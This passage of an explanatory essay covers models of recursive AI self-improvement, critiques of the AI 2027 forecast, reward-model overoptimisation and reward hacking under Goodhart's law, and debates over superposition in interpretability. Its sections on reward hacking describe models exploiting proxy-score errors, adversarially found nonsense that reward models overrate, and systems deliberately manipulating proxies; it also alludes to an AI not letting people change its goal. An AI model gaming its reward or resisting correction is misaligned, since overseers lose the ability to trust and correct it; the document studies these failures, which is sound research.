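In the second row, feedback makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier, although R_AI stays below a fifth of its threshold. In the third, R_AI is only slightly above 1 for a while and falls below it again before AGI arrives, yet superintelligence comes 71 years earlier than without feedback. A government that knew which side of the threshold AI development was on could therefore infer less than it might expect about how long it has to prepare.

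The scenarios also depend on β, which determines how steeply research gets harder near the limit. Burtsev sets it to 2. If it were 3, the highest R_AI in the third row would be 0.70 and there would be no runaway self-improvement. If it were 1, the highest would be 2.1. Burtsev presents the dates as consequences of his assumptions rather than forecasts.

### Two laboratories

Laboratories also learn from one another, through published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 as much further improvement there and 0.5 as much at the other. If the two were isolated, each would have a reproduction number of 0.6, so any improvement would die out.

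Together, the two laboratories pass the threshold. An improvement of 1 at the first laboratory leads to further improvements of 0.6 there and 0.5 at the second. The next round gives 0.61 and 0.60, and the one after that about 0.67 at each. The total per round grows from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33. The joint reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

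A regulator that tested each laboratory separately would conclude that neither was close to runaway improvement. Reducing what they pass to each other from 0.5 to below 0.4 would bring the joint number below 1, so secrecy between laboratories could slow an explosion. But secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to measure the number. Burtsev's model doesn't include the effect of secrecy on safety research.

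### Which numbers has anyone measured?

Eth and Davidson's r is a special case of R_AI. They assume that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research effort, which means χa is 1. Research gets harder at a rate of 1/r, so R_AI equals r. While people still do some of the research, χa is probably below 1. If r is 1.2 and χa is 0.5, R_AI is only 0.6.

| Quantity | What researchers know about it |
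|---|---|
| Speed of progress, v | Benchmarks and costs give rough measurements, which disagree about recent changes |
| Delay, τ | Developers could observe it; Burtsev assumes half a year |
| How fast research gets harder, σ | Estimates of r are the closest thing, and range from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Gain from better AI, a | Burtsev tries values from 0.5 to 15, with no direct estimate |
| Share that survives, χ | Burtsev assumes that it is now one half |
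| Transfer between laboratories | Burtsev chooses illustrative values |

The closest evidence on a and χ comes from studies of how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. The gap between eight and two illustrates why χ matters. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman similarly says that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because other parts of the work become bottlenecks.

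R_AI depends on how much more AI helps research as it improves, so a single estimate of how much it helps can't determine R_AI. If a one-unit increase in x raised the boost to research from 1.5 times to 2 times, χa would be ln(2/1.5), or about 0.29. Researchers would need to measure the boost for at least two generations of AI and rule out other reasons for the change. They would also need σ in the same units.

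Despite these gaps, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes safety rules based on a similar model. Developers would certify a system as safe based on a calculation from monitoring data, and shut it down automatically if it crossed a threshold. Such a rule needs a precise measurement. If the estimate is 1.2, a 20% error is enough to put the true value on the other side of the threshold. In Garki, by contrast, malaria was so far above its threshold that even a tenfold error wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

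### The AI 2027 timeline model

Forecasters have to make predictions before these measurements are available. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. To support it, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI would match the best human programmers. One of their models extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI agents can complete. They gave about a 40% to 45% chance that the trend follows a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

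In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique. One of its main points was that this curve becomes infinite on a date that hardly depends on where it starts. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, and the third takes 4.05, then infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. The table shows how long an AI would need to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

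| Horizon at the start | If each doubling takes 10% less time | If every doubling takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 65 months |
| 15 seconds | 43 months | 94 months |
| A thousandth of a second | 48 months | 164 months |

With the accelerating curve, an AI whose horizon was almost a million times shorter would reach the goal only 11 months later. So the model would have predicted superhuman programmers within about four years almost regardless of what METR had found AI could do. The data still affected the prediction through the length of the first doubling, but the curve becomes infinite because of the 10%, which the modellers chose.

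titotal also showed that several different curves fitted the past data reasonably well and then diverged widely, and found places where the code didn't match its written description. titotal had no objection to rough toy models as an exercise, but did object to people basing major life decisions on this one.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, which moved its forecasts later. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If AI ever reaches that point, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This is a good argument about the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

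The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It forecast the full automation of coding several years later than the old model did, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In February 2026 Kwa reduced the new model to eight parameters and got a forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's summary. A model this small makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. But agreement between the two models would be weak evidence for the date, because the smaller one is based on the larger.

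### A sudden change in the loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seemed to show AI progress speeding up sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts new text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure when they agree on safety standards.

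Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

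Loss measures how far AI has progressed, and the slope of the loss curve corresponds roughly to Burtsev's v, which doesn't determine R_AI. More computing power or better data could make the slope steeper without any help from AI, so a steeper slope doesn't show that AI has begun to improve itself explosively.

It is also hard to explain such a sudden change by saying that R_AI crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's equation, amplification starts from zero and grows gradually as R_AI rises above 1. If R_AI and the baseline are constant and progress is speeding up, it can be at most R_AI times as fast as it was one delay earlier. With an R_AI of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a sevenfold speedup would take more than five years. For it to happen within half a year, R_AI would have to be above 7, which is higher than in any of Burtsev's main scenarios. This comparison is rough because x measures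 the cost of completing tasks rather than the loss.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research all at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

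According to Techkoll, two indices that combine results from many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, didn't speed up at the time of this break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so test scores can rise while the loss stays flat. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR also found an acceleration in 2026 in Anthropic's curve, but a less clear one.

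Anthropic's results on Epoch AI's index raise a similar question. Its models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited AI agents that help with research. But OpenAI's rate of improvement had risen by about as much in 2024, when agents were much weaker and OpenAI had just introduced models trained to reason. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from this kind of training later.

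None of this shows that R_AI is below 1. AI helps with research at these companies, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this help is already speeding up the company's work, although no AI can yet develop its own successor without people. The loss curve is consistent with an R_AI above or below 1.

### How much time does a delay buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

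Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
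| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates are close to Lifland's but aren't independent confirmation, because both use models from the same group.

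These estimates aren't evidence about the threshold, because the modellers had to assume how strongly AI speeds up research before they could calculate any delay. If AI speeds up research much more or much less than they assumed, the real delays will be different.

Burtsev's equation helps to explain why the two policies differ. A single late start doesn't change the feedback loop, whereas a waiting period lengthens every cycle. Adding 60 days to the half-year delay in the earlier example lowers λ from about 0.126 to 0.113 per year. R_AI stays at 1.2 because it doesn't depend on the delay, so a waiting period can slow runaway improvement but can't stop it.

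A waiting period could also help researchers measure the feedback. Staff keep using the old model while the new one is off limits, so the company could compare how much research they get done before and after the switch. Two weeks is short for this, and successive models may differ too little for the effect to be distinguishable from normal variation in research output. A company could get a clearer answer by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams for a few months.

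## How far can an imperfect measure be optimised?

Developers train AI systems on proxies, scores that usually rise and fall with what the developers want. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Training on human ratings works up to a point, although the law, taken literally, would mean that it never does. The law also gives no way to find that point.

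The question becomes mathematical if we let V be the true value of an answer and X the error in its score, so that the proxy is

U = V + X

Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps only those with the highest U. What happens to their average V as the developer becomes more selective?

### Where a high score comes from

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true value, V, and an error, X. The two are independent, and each follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 10 is then most likely to be 5 from value and 5 from error. This even split is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 from one and 0 from the other, because the normal distribution makes a single extreme value so improbable. Half of any score is true value on average, so the average answer always improves as the score rises.

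We can keep the error's average and standard deviation the same but make its probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which falls much more slowly. An error of 10 is then still rare, but far less rare than before. A score of 10 is now about 18,000 times as likely to be all error as to be half error.

| Score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
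| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

In the last column, true value peaks at a score of around 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average for answers nobody has selected.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the benefit of selection eventually vanishes. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit. They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in these theorems extreme selection is useless rather than harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*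 (2025), optimisation remains useful when true value has a heavier tail than the error.

### Tails in real reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers usually penalise it for differing from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give it than the original was, and they average this over the trained model's answers.

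Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³. Raising that probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 if t is 1,000 and only 0.0003 if t is a million, so a model can earn a high average by very rarely giving answers with extremely high scores. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t. The theorem shows that a model with high average reward and low divergence exists in the heavy-tailed case, but not that training would find it.

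Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed by using two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A chat model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain about 0.02 in average reward, so exploiting that sequence would not be worthwhile.

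In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the rewards heavy-tailed, for example by raising each to the eighth power while keeping its sign. They then used a stronger reward model to judge answer quality. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed. With a penalty that punishes large increases in an answer's probability more severely, it usually rose and levelled off.

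This change left the answers in the same order, so it would not affect a developer who picked the highest-scoring ones. But it made training push the model more strongly toward rare high scores. The tail of a score is therefore an imperfect guide to the tail of its error. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that searches directly for token sequences and finds nonsense that a reward model scores abnormally high, so ordinary answers may not reveal how bad the model's worst errors are.

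Light-tailed error guarantees success only if it is also independent of the true value, V, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals V except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. But a score of 10 requires either an answer ten standard deviations better than average or a middling answer with an error of at least 4.5 standard deviations. The second is far more common, so selecting for extreme scores yields answers whose true value is at most 1.

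Optimising a measure can reduce true value when the measure's error depends on that value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low, and optimisation drives true value to zero, its minimum. True value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

### Leaving out things people value

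A proxy's error is not independent of true value if raising the proxy score uses up something that people value but the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where the AI's goal includes only some of the attributes that people value. They prove that if the AI's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

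The main theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" concerns worlds where moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. In such a world, optimising any proxy that omits some attributes people value eventually pushes their overall utility below any given level, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. Suppose that the proxy is revenue plus engagement, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the system starts at the first row of this table.

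| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. The final step raises the proxy by 1% and cuts utility by about 12%.

The theorem assumes that all the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the AI can always gain a little more of the attributes its proxy measures by giving up some of those the proxy omits. This is reasonable for a news feed with a fixed number of slots, but less so for an explanation of a proof, which can often become both more accurate and clearer. If the AI keeps the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does.

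Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep gaining if they regularly change the proxy to whatever they currently value most. This works only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. The last condition can't be taken for granted, as we saw with the off-switch game. The theorem is narrower than the claim that extreme optimisation of almost any goal causes extinction, and it doesn't locate the turning point in a real system.

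### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for the turning point in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This required far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

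"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimising a language model's answers against a proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. In both cases, as the proxy score went up, the gold score, which stands in for the true objective, rose, peaked and then fell. The paper plots the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

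The curves below fit the gold score well. The score starts at zero, and α and β are estimated separately for each method. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain has vanished | Twice as far as the peak | About 2.7 times as far |

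Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n peak is then at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain vanishes at d = 4, which means picking the best of about 24 million. The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates of α and β. If β were actually 10% smaller, d would be 11% larger at the best-of-n peak and 56% larger at the reinforcement learning peak.

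Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

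### Over-optimisation in current training

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to predict how high the peak can be. They reduce the problem to picking the largest of many normally distributed numbers after seeing M comparisons between pairs of them. In this model the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(ln M), and the KL divergence that developers allow should grow as ln M. They tested the first prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √(ln M) fitted the peaks closely, though ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The 500-fold increase in comparisons over that range raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

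Collecting fresh data during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times would add βd ln k to the gold score, if α and β stayed the same. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that grades each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The same curve appears with this method. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and checked it with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Hiding a random 30% to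 50% of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to between 16 and 18 points.

A better judge helps, but it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a medical model trained with a weak judge scored highest on an outside test at step 200, while one trained with a strong judge was still improving when training ended. But even with the strong judge, evaluators who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern when a proxy omits things that compete with what it counts.

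A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not show how far a model can be optimised against it before the model gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before deciding with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the judges that answer at once reached a higher peak gold rating. With one reasoning judge, the model's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

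### What the mathematics added to the slogan

Small models clarified this subject partly through a prediction that failed. If errors are normal and independent of true value, the gold score can never fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so they concluded that there was another kind of error, probably because optimisation had pushed answers beyond what the proxy had learned to judge. Kwa and colleagues found light tails and suspected that error and value were not independent. Nobody could have drawn such conclusions from Goodhart's law as a saying, because it is compatible with almost any result.

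The models are less useful for finding the peak in advance, because α and β have to be estimated from experiments that use a gold score developers trust. If that score is expensive, developers can train on a cheap proxy, check the gold score occasionally and stop when it falls. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so they used it only for periodic checks.

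Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no trusted judge. They measured how closely a model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the rubric. In all four of their runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from a panel of strong judges. But the panel used the same rubric, so neither measure would detect harm to something the rubric omits. Gao and colleagues' gold model has a similar limitation, because it can't be used to find where its own judgements differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

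## Does showing that something can happen show that it does? The superposition model

Developers could more easily catch a system that manipulates its score if they could see how it reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to work out what trained networks compute internally, and Amodei hopes it will succeed before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

A neuron in a neural network combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known example responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

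Researchers suspected that networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as "contains a curve") than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which they called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to show this happening.

### Two features on a line, five in a plane

The network squeezes a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original list:

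h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions that represent each feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b contains one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. If present, it is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

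Suppose there are two features and h is a single number. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or point them in opposite directions along a line, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is present, with a strength of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is right. Without ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are too low by 0.5.

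Overlapping therefore causes errors only when both features are present. If the features are equally important, overlapping them gives an average squared error of p²/3, while dropping one and always guessing its average gives p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error if one is dropped | Error if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
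| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The better arrangement switches abruptly when p passes 4/7, or about 57%. The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, overlapping the two is better than dropping the second only when p is below 16%. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt switches both in similar calculations and in small networks they trained across a range of values.

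When h has two numbers, each feature is an arrow in a plane. When features of differing importance are always present, the network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When five equally important features are each present 5% of the time, their arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A feature with a strength of 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative signals, and a slightly negative b reduces the positive ones.

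A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a large network could store many rare features with little interference. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to their model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If real networks overlap their features in this way, researchers have to separate the features before they can read them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations of one layer, h, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

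h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation close while keeping most f's at zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons.

Anthropic researchers applied this method to a one-layer language model in 2023. People could understand many of the resulting features, and turning one up changed the model's text in predictable ways. In 2024 the company extracted millions of features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the method also worked on an image network, where it found curve detectors that nobody could see in individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

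The practical results were weaker. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Researchers have also questioned what a sensible-looking feature proves. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. They point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Training forces a sparse autoencoder to describe activations as sums of a few features,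 so finding such a description is weak evidence that the network works that way.

### A pioneer changes his mind

Nick Cammarata helped find the early evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence. He says the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have. The circuit that first illustrated superposition seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read back out, but he says no later neuron does so.

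He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

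This is evidence against the toy model as a description of image networks, because features in the toy model overlap for lack of space. But the basic version of the model couldn't have produced Cammarata's alternative. Its features are independent, so it has no related features, such as sports cars and taxis, to merge into one. The paper studies correlated features only in later experiments.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, though he reports similar results in other models, some with trillions of parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier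 model were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentage depends on how one counts a neuron's functions and on how many weak activations one includes. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one function that later expanded, but a stricter judge might count two or three.

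### Measuring neurons in language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas more systematically on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and what its output did, and sorted these roles into groups. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

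Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A second AI model, given the descriptions, was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are harder than asking whether a description sounds sensible, because a wrong description would usually fail them.

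Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the John of the New Testament. It adds the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if one considers only what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

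They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across neurons without being stored in an arbitrary mixture.

### The replies

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that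 some readers had taken his claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

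Even if each of those 286,000 neurons has a one-line description, nobody can read them all to understand how the model chose one token. The study doesn't contradict the claim that about 90% of poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately. But the study shows that the 92.2% figure was favourable, because Tigges and colleagues left alone an extra expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

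The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, about the texts. It points out that safety researchers mainly want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

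### Where compression might occur

Superposition may occur in some parts of a language model but not in others. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks running close to full capacity compress features in this stream but not in their neurons. Two of her reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

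Llama-3.1-8B illustrates that need. It has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so unless a great many neurons write in the same directions, most neurons' outputs must partly overlap with others.

The basic toy model is more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. Its h is a weighted sum with no ReLU applied, so nothing makes its individual coordinates more meaningful than other directions. Elhage and colleagues also trained tiny networks to compute absolute values in superposition. This is closer to what neurons do, but it too shows only that such computation can happen.

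Being able to interpret a model's neurons would not be enough to interpret the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that when components communicate through a narrow residual stream, two components that never work together can still appear strongly connected. Someone reading the weights could mistake this interference for part of the model's reasoning.

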